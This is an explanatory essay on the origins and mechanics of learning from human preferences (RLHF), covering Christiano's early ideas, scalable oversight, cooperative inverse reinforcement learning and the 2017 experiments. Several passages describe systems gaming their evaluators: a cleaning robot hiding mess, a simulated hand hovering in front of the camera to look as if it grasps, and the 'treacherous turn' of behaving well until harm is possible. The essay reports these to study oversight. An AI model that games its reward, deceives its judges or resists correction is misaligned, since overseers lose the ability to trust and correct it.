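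Two shorter posts contain related ideas. *Reward engineering* proposes, in a single sentence, that a learner should predict human judgements and use the predictions in place of the judgements themselves. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano suggested showing a classifier two recordings and training it to pick the one made by a human, so that a second program could learn to behave more like a person. In that scheme, a machine makes the comparisons. The 2017 paper credits Wilson and colleagues with the practice of asking people about pairs of clips.

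Christiano also saw that a judge could be wrong. Suppose someone asks a program for an original picture, and it copies an old one with a few changes. The program needs only one picture to copy, but a judge may have to check every existing picture to catch it. Even a judge who is smarter than the program can miss the copying, because the judge did not see how the picture was made. Christiano tentatively suggested having the program reveal or explain how it had produced the picture, but the 2017 method included no such step.

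### The cleaning robot's inspector

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem that arises when the designer knows the right objective, or has a way to evaluate it, but evaluating it often would take too many resources.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a robot that cleans offices. The real objective might be how happy the user would be with the office after inspecting it for a few hours. If each inspection takes three hours and the robot needs 10,000 practice runs, inspecting them all would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. The designer therefore has to use a measure that is quicker to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained only to minimise visible dirt may hide the mess, or throw away a stray mobile phone along with the sweet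 wrappers instead of putting the phone aside for its owner.

Amodei and colleagues proposed combining a few time-consuming judgements with many quick ones. They called the general problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning, and their account draws heavily on an earlier essay by Christiano. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its runs, perhaps 10 percent, but the designer cares about its performance on all of them. The agent could learn from the rewarded runs alone, but this is very slow. A better learner would also use those rewards to find out which quick signals predict them. The cleaning robot might discover that the answer to "is the room clean?" usually agrees with the three-hour inspection, and later that looking for dirt usually gives the same result as asking.

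This arrangement should also give the robot a reason to be open with the user. If it sweeps the mess under the rug, the user will say the room is clean and the inspector will disagree, so the robot can no longer rely on the user's easily obtained feedback. But if the full inspection also misses the hidden mess, the robot has no reason to avoid hiding it.

One method they listed was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions to fill in the missing values. They also proposed a series of experiments that would begin with simple control problems such as balancing a pole, go on to Atari games, and then try a task with a more complex reward. If the learning was efficient enough, a person could supply that reward directly, and they named robot locomotion as a natural candidate.

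A year later, Christiano, Amodei and four others published experiments on pole balancing, simulated robots and Atari games, with people as judges. The 2017 paper looks much like that plan carried out, with one substantial change. The plan let the agent see the true reward occasionally, but in the experiments with human judges it learned only from their comparisons.

### A game with one informed player

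The 2017 paper also relates its work to a theory by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They thought that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, was a poor way to give a robot the right objective. A robot that watches someone drink coffee in the morning would adopt the goal of having coffee itself, when its goal should be for the person to get what they want. The method also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them, whereas someone teaching a robot to make coffee would slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are.

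"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" defined a game of that name for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, the human's, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a range of possible rewards and narrows them down by watching what the human does.

In their small example, the two players make office supplies. A number θ (theta) between 0 and 1 measures how much the human likes paperclips compared with staples:

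reward = θ × (number of paperclips) + (1 − θ) × (number of staples)

The human moves first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.51, so the human prefers paperclips very slightly, and that the robot began by thinking every value equally likely. If the human simply makes the two items they like best, the robot sees two paperclips, concludes that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and makes 90 more. The human does better by making one of each, provided the robot understands this as a sign that they hardly mind which they get:

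| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 1.02 | 90 paperclips | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as an expert would when working alone is not always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects expert behavior. In their example, the human gives up 0.02 points to teach the robot something worth 4.1 points.

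The theory also addresses Bostrom's worry about systems that resist correction. A robot that is unsure what the human wants can treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is doing something wrong. Amodei and colleagues mention this use of the theory, though they thought practical systems with a rich enough model of people were still far off.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their work "could also be seen" as an instance of this game, in which the human can only state preferences. The connection is fairly loose. In the theory, the human takes the robot's learning into account when choosing actions, but the people who judged the clips in 2017 had no understanding of the algorithm. The 2017 agent also only maximises its current estimate of the reward, so its training gives it no particular incentive to allow itself to be switched off. The paper names Akrour and colleagues, not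 the game, as the source of its basic approach.

### The motives stated in 2017

Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown of OpenAI wrote the 2017 paper with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Both companies announced the results in mid-June and presented the work as safety research. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) begins by saying that one step towards safe AI is "to remove the need for humans to write goal functions", because a simple stand-in for a complex goal, or a goal that is slightly wrong, can lead to dangerous behaviour. Bostrom and Russell had given the same reason. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* introduces the project as part of the work of the company's technical safety team. In closing, DeepMind put more weight on usefulness and looked forward to systems that people without expertise could teach.

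Christiano and colleagues began their paper with the practical point that deep reinforcement learning could have a much greater impact if it did not depend on a well-specified reward. They then gave the examples of the table and the egg, and only after that linked the same difficulty to the concerns of Bostrom, Russell and Amodei. They described communicating people's real objectives to agents as a significant step towards addressing those concerns, but did not claim to solve them.

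The texts probably order the two motives differently because they were written for different readers. I see no sign that the motives conflicted. When OpenAI released code for the method, its *Gathering human feedback* gave both in one sentence, describing the technique as a step towards safe AI that also applied to problems whose rewards are hard to specify.

OpenAI also admitted in 2017 that the method worked only as well as human evaluators could judge which behavior looked right. In one test, evaluators thought a simulated robot hand was grasping an object when it was only hovering between the object and the camera.

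### Christiano's account in 2023

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on the method and gave a more pessimistic view of it than the announcements had. He recalled believing since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions by their expected consequences, and to train it to do what they rated highly. But he expected simple versions of this to run into difficulties and thought they might not work at all.

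One difficulty was that consequences are hard to evaluate. Another was the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it can do serious harm, then acts too quickly for anyone to correct it. Good ratings during training give little protection against this, because such a system would behave well during training and earn them too.

Christiano worked on the method anyway because, by his account, most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical for more mundane reasons. They therefore had little interest in how it might fail with very capable systems. He also wanted to build more ambitious methods on top of it, all of which involved learning from expensive judgements. In one of these, debate, an AI system defends its answer against another system in front of a human judge. He had considered starting with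 simulated judgements, but his manager, Amodei, convinced him that using real people would be more compelling.

People tend to remember their own motives too favourably, but Christiano's earlier writing supports much of this account. *Efficient feedback* describes the cost of judgements as a problem, and his example of the copied picture shows that he already knew a judge could be fooled. His report of the conversations is the only evidence of what other researchers believed before 2017.

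He gave an example of the unsolved part in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and give up everything the system could do that they don't understand. Asking them to compare two such designs would not help.

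The term "scalable oversight" has since shifted towards a harder problem. In 2016 it referred to the problem that good judgements took too long to make. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines it as supervising systems whose abilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. The 2017 method let systems learn much more from a limited number of human judgements, which helps with the first problem but very little with the second.

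### Did it make AI safer or just more useful?

Some people who share Christiano's concern about AI think his work did more harm than good. They argue mainly that RLHF made AI systems more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, describing it as nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3.

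Christiano disagreed about the cause. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and held a conversation, and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. He believed that training it to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also thought other people would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first appeared. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at between 200 and 500 billion dollars, which makes 10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano probably accepted that. He guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, human-level AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic still thought the money unusually harmful, because a larger share of it would go directly towards building such systems.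 These are all guesses, and it is hard to see how anyone could check them.

The evidence on the cause is a little better. The critic pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft launched in early 2023, which was a much worse product than ChatGPT and had apparently been trained without RLHF. If so, this counts against Christiano's claim that imitation would have worked nearly as well, but the account of Sydney's training was an outsider's guess. Other commenters compared two OpenAI models, one trained on answers that people had rated highly and its successor trained with RLHF. Christiano knew of direct comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement, though the two models may have learned from different data.

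Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little harm but also little good. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. I think he is right, but this applies to the harm as well as the good. He therefore has to show that a few years' head start helped safety research more than it helped the companies selling chatbots, and he offers reasons to believe this but no measurement.

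Another objection is that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a system to stop doing things that look bad but not things that are bad and look fine, like the hand in front of the camera. Christiano answered that researchers can still study systems trained without RLHF. They can also deliberately train a system with a weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results, which produces realistic examples of the failure they are worried about. This seems to me a good answer for researchers, but it is less reassuring about a company that has a product to release and no stronger judge to check it.

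The argument has since widened to scalable oversight in general. *Safetywashing* (2024) records the complaint that getting very capable systems to do what people want is simply a late stage of building them, and so hardly counts as safety research. It also records the opposite view, that nobody could supervise such systems without this work, and calls both "dubious intuitive arguments". Christiano had made a related concession in 2023, saying he did not think progress on RLHF was automatically progress on alignment. He wanted each new piece of research to show which important failure it would help to fix.

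## How the 2017 algorithm learned a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues set four requirements for their 2017 method. It should work for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, let people without expertise teach the agent, scale to large problems, and take little of people's time.

Each of the older methods failed at least one of these tests. Inverse reinforcement learning needs a demonstration, TAMER needs a trainer to watch all of the agent's practice, and Akrour and colleagues' method of learning from rankings had worked only on small problems.

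The 2017 method uses two neural networks, a reward model and a policy. The reward model learns from a few hundred or a few thousand human comparisons to predict which behaviour people prefer. The policy trains for hundreds of hours with those predictions as its reward. People only have to make enough comparisons to train the reward model, however long the policy trains.

### Three processes at once

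Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator. The reward model predicts a reward for every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of it.
2. The system takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's latest practice and shows them to a person side by side.
3. A training program refits the reward model to the answers collected so far.

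These processes run at the same time. The policy keeps practising while the person makes a comparison, and it uses the newest version of the reward model, so its reward keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that tolerate this. They kept the settings that already worked with ordinary rewards, except for one that they adjusted to make the simulated robots try more varied actions.

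The person can say that the left clip is better, that the right clip is better, that the two tie, or that they can't tell. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs that the person can't judge. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. They chose clips of one to two seconds based on how long people took to answer. With very short clips, people spent most of that time working out what they were looking at, so making the clips slightly longer added almost no time.

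People who judged Atari clips first played the game for five minutes. The researchers instructed them to consider only what happened in the clip, so an agent got no credit for having more lives left. The researchers also blacked out the score in the networks' input images, because the reward model could in theory have learned to read the score instead of learning what good play looks like.

### From summed rewards to a probability

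A judge gives one answer about two whole clips, but the policy needs a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues connected the two with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip 1, and R₂ the same sum for clip 2. Then:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here exp(R) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power R. Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the probability that the person prefers the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. In the same way, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. A gap of 1 in summed reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

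In this formula, mistakes all but vanish when one clip is much better than the other. Real people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random, which changes the probability in the example to:

0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71

Training makes the predictions fit the answers by reducing a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For each pair of clips, this is:

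loss = −μ₁ × log P(clip 1 preferred) − μ₂ × log P(clip 2 preferred)

If the person picks clip 1, μ₁ (mu) is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they pick clip 2, it is the other way round, and for a tie both are 0.5. With natural logarithms, the example gives:

| Person's answer | Loss |
|---|---|
| Clip 1 is better | 0.35 |
| Tie | 0.79 |
| Clip 2 is better | 1.23 |

A reward model that gave every clip the same sum would score 0.69 on every pair, whatever the answer.

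The allowance for random answers matters most when the two clips' sums are far apart. If the sums differ by 10, the basic formula gives the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen. A person who chose it by mistake would produce a loss of 10, as much as 29 correct answers like the one in the table, and training would distort the reward model to fit that mistake. With the allowance, the worse clip always has at least a 5 percent chance of being chosen, and the same mistake produces a loss of about 3.

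When the person picks clip 2, training raises the predicted rewards for the steps in clip 2 and lowers those for the steps in clip 1. A single choice doesn't show which moment decided it. But in the game Pong, a ball getting past the opponent's paddle will appear in many preferred clips and few rejected ones, while the background appears equally often in both. After enough pairs, the reward model predicts a high reward for the ball getting past and none for the background. The policy can then learn from individual moments, even though people compared only whole clips.

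### Do people add up rewards?

The formula assumes that a judge adds up the reward inside each clip and ignores the situation it started from and what is about to happen when it ends. This assumption is questionable, particularly because the 2017 clips generally started from different situations. Wilson and colleagues had started both clips from the same situation, which required being able to reset the simulator to any situation they chose.

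Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a counterexample with two clips of a fast car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall when the clip ends. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, because the scrape lowers the reward and the coming crash is outside the clip, but most people would surely prefer the second.

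"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" proposes that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. The test used 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned the rules of a game about a delivery van. Regret predicted their answers with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret formula typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57 percent and the summed-reward formula about 54 percent, a small but real difference. With plenty of comparisons, both formulas led to near-optimal routes for the van, though regret did so more often when comparisons were scarce.

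The 2017 judges were told to consider only events in the clip, and so to ignore the coming crash, which probably brought their choices closer to the formula. Summed reward has remained the usual choice anyway. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), it still appeals to researchers because it makes learning a reward simpler and so much work already builds on it.

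### A constant that no comparison can reveal

If the reward model in the earlier example added 10 to its prediction for every step, and each clip lasted 25 steps, both sums would rise by 250, to 252 and 251. The difference between them would still be 1, so the predicted probability would still be 0.73 and the loss would not change. Collecting more comparisons therefore cannot determine whether the model should add the 10.

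Doubling every predicted reward changes the sums to 4 and 2 and raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, so the answers contain some information about the rewards' scale, though the best policy does not depend on it.

Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the predicted rewards to average zero and rescaled them to a fixed spread before the policy received them. They set the standard deviation, a measure of spread, to 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. Using 0.05 let them keep the learning settings that worked with the games' real scores.

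Whether the algorithm works at all can depend on normalisation. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes rebuilding the system as a side project. His training runs failed for a couple of months because his program normalised the rewards and the pixels incorrectly. The reward model's accuracy looked fine throughout. The arithmetic above shows how this can happen, at least for the rewards, because a reward model can predict every comparison correctly and still give the policy rewards that are far too high or too low.

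### Runs that never end

An unknown constant added to each step's reward does no harm when every run lasts equally long, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount. If a run can end early, the constant can reverse the goal. Knox and colleagues use the example of a task in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. A reward with 2 points added to every step fits the same comparisons equally well, but the agent now gains 1 point per step, so the best policy is never to arrive.

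Ending runs early can also make an algorithm look better than it is. In the standard pole-balancing task, the run ends when the pole falls. Any reward model that predicts a positive number for every step will teach the agent to keep the pole up, even if the model has learned nothing from the judges, because longer runs earn more. In mountain car, the run ends when the car reaches the hilltop, so predicting a negative number for every step will teach the agent to get there quickly. The documentation for imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and comparisons, notes that getting the sign of the reward right is enough to solve both tasks. It also cites a method for learning from demonstrations that reached a third of an expert's performance without seeing any demonstrations.

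This is why Christiano and colleagues removed such rules. When a robot fell over, the run continued, and the hidden reward instead included a penalty that the agent could learn about only through the comparisons. In the Atari games, the program still restarted the game after the last life but gave the agent no signal of the restart, which turned many short games into one continuous game. By default, the imitation library now blocks training with the 2017 algorithm on tasks whose runs vary in length.

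### Three reward models and a choice of questions

The reward model for a robot was a small network with two layers of 64 units. For the Hopper, that means about 5,000 adjustable weights, and the main experiments with human judges used only 700 answers to fit them. A network of that size can easily memorise the answers without learning what they have in common.

To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the answers, in which some answers appeared more than once and others not at all. For each model, they held back about 37 percent of the answers for testing and adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the test loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They then normalised each model's predictions, because each model could have settled on a different constant, and averaged them to get the policy's reward.

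The system also used the three models to choose which comparisons to ask for. It drew about ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each model predict the answer for every pair, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. This method selects for disagreement between the models, which is slightly different from uncertainty, though OpenAI described the pairs as those where the agent is most uncertain. If all three models give a pair a 50 percent chance either way, perhaps because the clips are equally good, the predictions are uncertain but identical, so the system leaves that pair out.

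Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and wrote that it made results worse on some tasks. Ideally, they thought, the system would calculate how valuable each answer was likely to be, as Akrour and colleagues had done in APRIL. Three invented pairs show how this can change the choice. The last column gives the expected information, which is how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty about which of the three models is right:

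| Pair | Predicted chance that clip 1 wins (three models) | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |
| B | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.027 | 0.08 bits |
| C | 0.05, 0.05, 0.35 | 0.020 | 0.11 bits |

The 2017 rule would select pair B because the predictions vary most there, but pair C is the better choice. All three models treat the judge's answer on pair B as fairly uncertain, so it would be weak evidence for any of them. On pair C, two models give clip 2 a probability of winning close to 1, so a vote for clip 1 would be strong evidence against both.

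Later experiments support that preference. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared rules for choosing questions on 12 simulated control tasks, with a budget of 60 questions each. They combined each rule with five methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including a group of separately trained models like the group used in 2017. Of the rules tested, which included disagreement, only expected information did at least as well as random questions with all five methods.

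It is less clear how much any such rule helps. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, trained simulated robots on comparisons from several judges with conflicting goals. They chose pairs at random because picking the most uncertain ones had brought only a modest gain. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a different rule on language models and also found little consistent benefit, although the rule made each round of questions and training take about 20 times as long. They tested only that rule, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and it did protect one weaker model from losing its general abilities during training. Choosing the questions looks like the part of the 2017 design that is easiest to do without. It should matter most when random pairs are nearly all alike, as they were in Wilson and colleagues' mountain car task.

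### When to ask

The system requests many comparisons at the start and fewer as training goes on. For the Atari games, people judged 500 pairs from an untrained policy that acted at random, and for the robots such pairs made up a quarter of all comparisons. In Atari, the reward model trained on these first judgments before the policy began to learn, because the policy might otherwise have picked up a bad habit from meaningless rewards and never lost it.

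After that, the rate of questions in the Atari games was roughly proportional to:

5 million / (T + 5 million)

where T is the number of frames of training so far. The rate falls to half its starting value after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. This schedule is a compromise. The reward model has to be reasonably good early on, but it also has to keep up with a policy that improves and reaches situations nobody has judged. For the same reason, the Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so the oldest of the 5,500 eventually dropped out. With human judges the schedule was only approximate, because contractors did not work at an even pace.

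People provide comparisons less often as training continues, but they do not stop. DeepMind explained that if feedback ends early, the policy keeps exploring and the reward model has to predict rewards for unfamiliar situations. Some of these predictions will be too high, and the policy will learn to reach those situations.

### Five hours of clips

The 2017 settings make it possible to work out how much of an Atari agent's practice people saw. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, at 15 steps per second of play, and people answered 5,500 questions about pairs of 25-step clips:

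| | Steps | Length at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| All practice | 50,000,000 | 926 hours |
| Clips shown to judges (5,500 × 2 × 25) | 275,000 | 5.1 hours |
| Share shown | 0.55% | |

Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Deep TAMER's trainers would have had to press a key about 2 million times to give an agent the same amount of practice.

Published accounts differ on the share of the agent's experience that people reviewed. The paper gives less than 1 percent, which is right for Atari. DeepMind and the summary that Christiano and colleagues published on the conference website both gave around 0.1 percent. That figure is too low by a factor of more than five for the Atari games, and it is also too low for the backflip that OpenAI taught the Hopper robot with about 900 answers. Each answer compared two 1.5-second clips, so the answers covered 45 minutes of footage, just over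 1 percent of the robot's 70 hours of practice.

Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of a typical Atari run in a footnote to one version of the paper. Answering about 5,000 questions takes roughly five hours and costs $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing takes about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor and costs about $25. They concluded that further savings on human feedback would have diminishing returns. On these figures, halving the number of questions would save $18 out of $61.

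DeepMind was less satisfied, and wrote in its announcement that the number of comparisons would have to fall before the method could be applied to real-world problems. Both views are reasonable. The footnote describes a game that a computer can play cheaply and much faster than real time, and that people can judge after five minutes of preparation. A physical robot would have to run nonstop for 39 days to collect 926 hours of practice, and a task that only a doctor could judge would cost far more than $36.

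The estimate also covers only one successful run, not the work needed to achieve it. Rahtz could train an agent to beat the computer at Pong for about $5, but he spent about $850 on computing over his eight-month project. Much of that paid for failed runs and for repeating runs to check that they had not succeeded by luck. On his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, settings that had worked once succeeded in only one of three further attempts.

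### What was new in 2017

Few parts of the algorithm were new. Its basic loop followed Akrour and colleagues, its use of paired clips followed Wilson and colleagues, and Daniel and colleagues had already used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which questions to ask. Christiano and colleagues described their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning.

The 2017 reward model learned its own features, which earlier researchers had mostly chosen by hand. For Atari games, it received four successive screen images, 28,224 numbers in all, and learned from the comparisons which patterns in them mattered. Learning features this way required more comparisons. APRIL had learned mountain car from about 15, while the 2017 experiments used hundreds for a robot and thousands for a game.

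Christiano and colleagues saved human time by showing people short clips. They estimated that each answer would have taken about ten times as long with whole attempts. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, using less than ten times the human time. They also did not need to reset the simulator, so they could take clips from anywhere in the agent's practice.

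The judges were people, whereas most earlier experiments had used simulated ones. Most of the 2017 judges were contractors who had a one- or two-sentence description of each task. One of the researchers judged two of the eight robot tasks because time was short. The researchers also gave all the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours, the only tasks that had no existing reward function.

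## What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on 18 tasks, 15 of which already had a reward function. For those 15, they hid the reward from the agent during training, then used it to measure what the agent had learned. The hidden reward also let them compare human answers with those of a simulated judge, which always picked the clip with the higher reward. They also trained agents on the reward itself, and hoped their method would come close to that result while giving the agent far less information.

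### Eight simulated robots

The robot tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum on a cart, which was about as hard as the tasks in earlier research, to making the four-legged Ant run. People answered 700 questions for each robot, and the simulated judge answered 350, 700 or 1,400. Most of the people were contractors, who worked from a short guide to good behaviour:

| Robot | Which clip to prefer |
|---|---|
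| Hopper | The one whose centre moves further right; if roughly tied, the higher one |
| Walker | The same |
| Swimmer | The one whose centre moves right faster |
| Cheetah | The one that moves right faster |
| Ant | The one standing upright, or failing that, the one whose centre is higher; if both or neither are upright, the one moving right faster |
| Reacher (an arm) | The one with the green dot on the arm closer to a red dot |
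| Pendulum | The one pointing roughly up |
| Double pendulum | The one with both parts pointing roughly up and the cart near the middle of the track |

With 700 answers, the method nearly matched training on the hidden reward on all eight tasks, although its training was less stable. People's answers were as useful as the simulated judge's on some robots and about half as useful on others.

Agents trained with 1,400 simulated answers did slightly better than those trained on the hidden reward, which is surprising because the answers all came from that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had accidentally shaped the reward by giving credit to whatever usually comes before success. For example, if the Hopper tends to crouch just before a good jump, clips that contain a jump will often contain a crouch too, so the reward model learns to predict some reward for crouching.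 The agent then gets credit as soon as it crouches, and doesn't have to work out that the crouch led to the jump.

The conference version of the paper adds two less interesting explanations. The difference may come from subtle changes in the relative scale of the rewards, or from the bonus that encouraged agents to vary their actions. Christiano and colleagues added that bonus when an agent learned from the reward model, to help it cope with a reward that kept changing. Their experiments don't distinguish between the three explanations, so the result is weak evidence that learned rewards are better than written ones.

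### The Ant that had to stand up

On the Ant task, the agent trained on people's answers did significantly better than the one trained on the same number of simulated answers, even though the researchers scored both by the reward used to generate the simulated answers.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* offers the contractors' guide as the explanation for the Ant result. Gym's documentation for the Ant robot lists a standard reward of 1 point per step for staying alive, plus the forward speed, minus penalties for effort and hard contact. Leaving the penalties aside, an upright Ant moving at 1 metre per second earns 2 points per step. If a fallen Ant lost only the point for staying alive and could slide along at 2.5 metres per second, it would earn more. A contractor following the guide would prefer the upright Ant however fast the other one slid. When neither Ant was upright,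 the guide favoured the one with its body higher off the ground, so the agent could earn credit for getting partway up.

This was useful reward shaping, and Christiano and colleagues remark that the simple bonus in the written reward, which was also meant to keep the robot upright, helped less. But the researchers had told the contractors in the guide that standing up matters, and could presumably have programmed the simulated judge with the same rule, since the simulator computes the robot's height and tilt. The contractors contributed an understanding of "standing upright" without anyone having to define it.

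### Seven Atari games

People answered 5,500 questions for each Atari game. The paper's text lists the simulated judge's totals as 350, 700 and 1,400, the same as for the robots, but this looks like a mistake, because the results it then describes use 3,300 and 5,500 simulated answers.

The contractors again had a guide. In Pong, for example, they were to favour clips in which the agent knocked the ball past the opponent's paddle and mark down clips in which the ball got past its own. If the agent was already dead when a clip began, they were to treat its play as average. The games turned out to be harder than the robots:

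| Game | What the guide asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Shoot enemy ships, don't get shot | Matched or came close to training on the score with 3,300 simulated answers |
| Pong | Get the ball past the opponent | The same |
| Seaquest | Shoot fish and submarines, pick up divers, don't run out of air | Nearly matched training on the score with simulated answers, but learned more slowly |
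| Qbert | Change the colour of blocks, don't fall off or hit enemies | The same with simulated answers; never beat the first level with human ones |
| Space Invaders | Shoot enemy ships, don't get shot | Never matched training on the score with simulated answers, but often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Break blocks, don't drop the ball | Never matched it; scored 20 with simulated answers, or 50 with enough of them |
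| Enduro | Pass cars, don't let cars pass | Human answers beat training on the score |

On most games, human answers worked as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human answers worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues list some likely reasons for the difference. People make mistakes, and the contractors who judged the same run may have used different standards. They also worked at uneven rates, so a large share of the answers could come from one short stretch of training, leaving other stretches almost unjudged. Better scheduling might have fixed that last problem.

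DeepMind was blunter about the failures in its announcement, saying the system "failed to work at all" in some games, including Qbert and Breakout. The paper describes the Breakout results more favorably, but the scores of 20 and 50 it mentions came from runs that used the simulated judge. The paper suggests that short clips of Qbert, in which a character hops around a pyramid of blocks, can be confusing and hard to evaluate.

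Enduro, a racing game, is the most interesting success. A car that drives at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so an agent that learns from the score has almost nothing to learn from. The simulated judge does not solve this, because it compares clips by the same score and rates two clips in which the car overtakes nobody as a tie. The human judges tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, although the guide had only asked them to favour passing. So here, unlike with the Ant, the judges themselves seem to have supplied the intermediate steps that a designer would otherwise have to write.

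DeepMind called the Enduro result superhuman, but it looks less remarkable beside the other algorithms in the paper. Training with human feedback produced a better player than training A3C, the researchers' standard algorithm for the Atari games, on the ordinary score. It only matched the published results of DQN, an older algorithm that had also learned from the ordinary score. A designer could therefore have got a good Enduro player by changing the learning algorithm and keeping the same reward.

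OpenAI also published animations with a bar showing how much approval the reward model predicts at each moment. The animations indicate that the model had learned to value oxygen in Seaquest, where the player's submarine has a limited air supply, and to anticipate points in Breakout and Pong.

### Three behaviours without a ready-made reward

The remaining three tasks were closer to the purpose of the method, since nobody had supplied a reward for them:

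- The Hopper learned to do one backflip after another and land upright each time. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours.
- The Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.
- In Enduro, the agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. This took about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play.

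The Enduro agent stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for what Christiano and colleagues call "a substantial fraction of the episode". It had trouble when the background changed, as it does in Enduro with the weather. The reward model had to learn from pixels which parts of the picture mattered, and it evidently had not fully learned to distinguish the cars from the scenery.

Rahtz independently reproduced this behaviour, also from human answers. The published code runs a version of Enduro with a time limit, so the weather never changes. The process takes about two and a half hours. A person spends the first hour judging 500 pairs of clips from an untrained agent. The reward model then trains on those answers for half an hour, and the agent trains for another hour while the person keeps judging clips.

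He also noticed that this many answers cover nearly every position the car can take on the road, so the reward model might have memorised which positions people liked without learning anything more general about keeping level. Memorising is good enough for a car on a simple road, but it would work less well for a robot in a kitchen, where no one could judge an example of every possible mess.

### A backflip in six lines of code

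OpenAI's staff also wrote a reward function for the backflip by hand, to compare the two approaches. It took them two hours. Put into words, the reward for each step is:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward speed)

The Farama Foundation's documentation for the Hopper shows what each term measures. Backward spin is how fast the torso is turning, in radians per second, and is negative if it turns forwards. Height is the torso's height in metres. Motor power is the torque setting at each of the three hinges times the speed at which that hinge is turning, added up over all three. It is positive when the motors push the hinges the way they are already turning. Backward speed is in metres per second.

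If the Hopper is spinning backwards at 5 radians per second with its motors idle and no backward drift, it earns 5 × 1.45 = 7.25 points for that step when its torso is 1.5 metres up. At half a metre, it earns 5 × 1.15 = 5.75. Height affects the reward, but far less than spin does.

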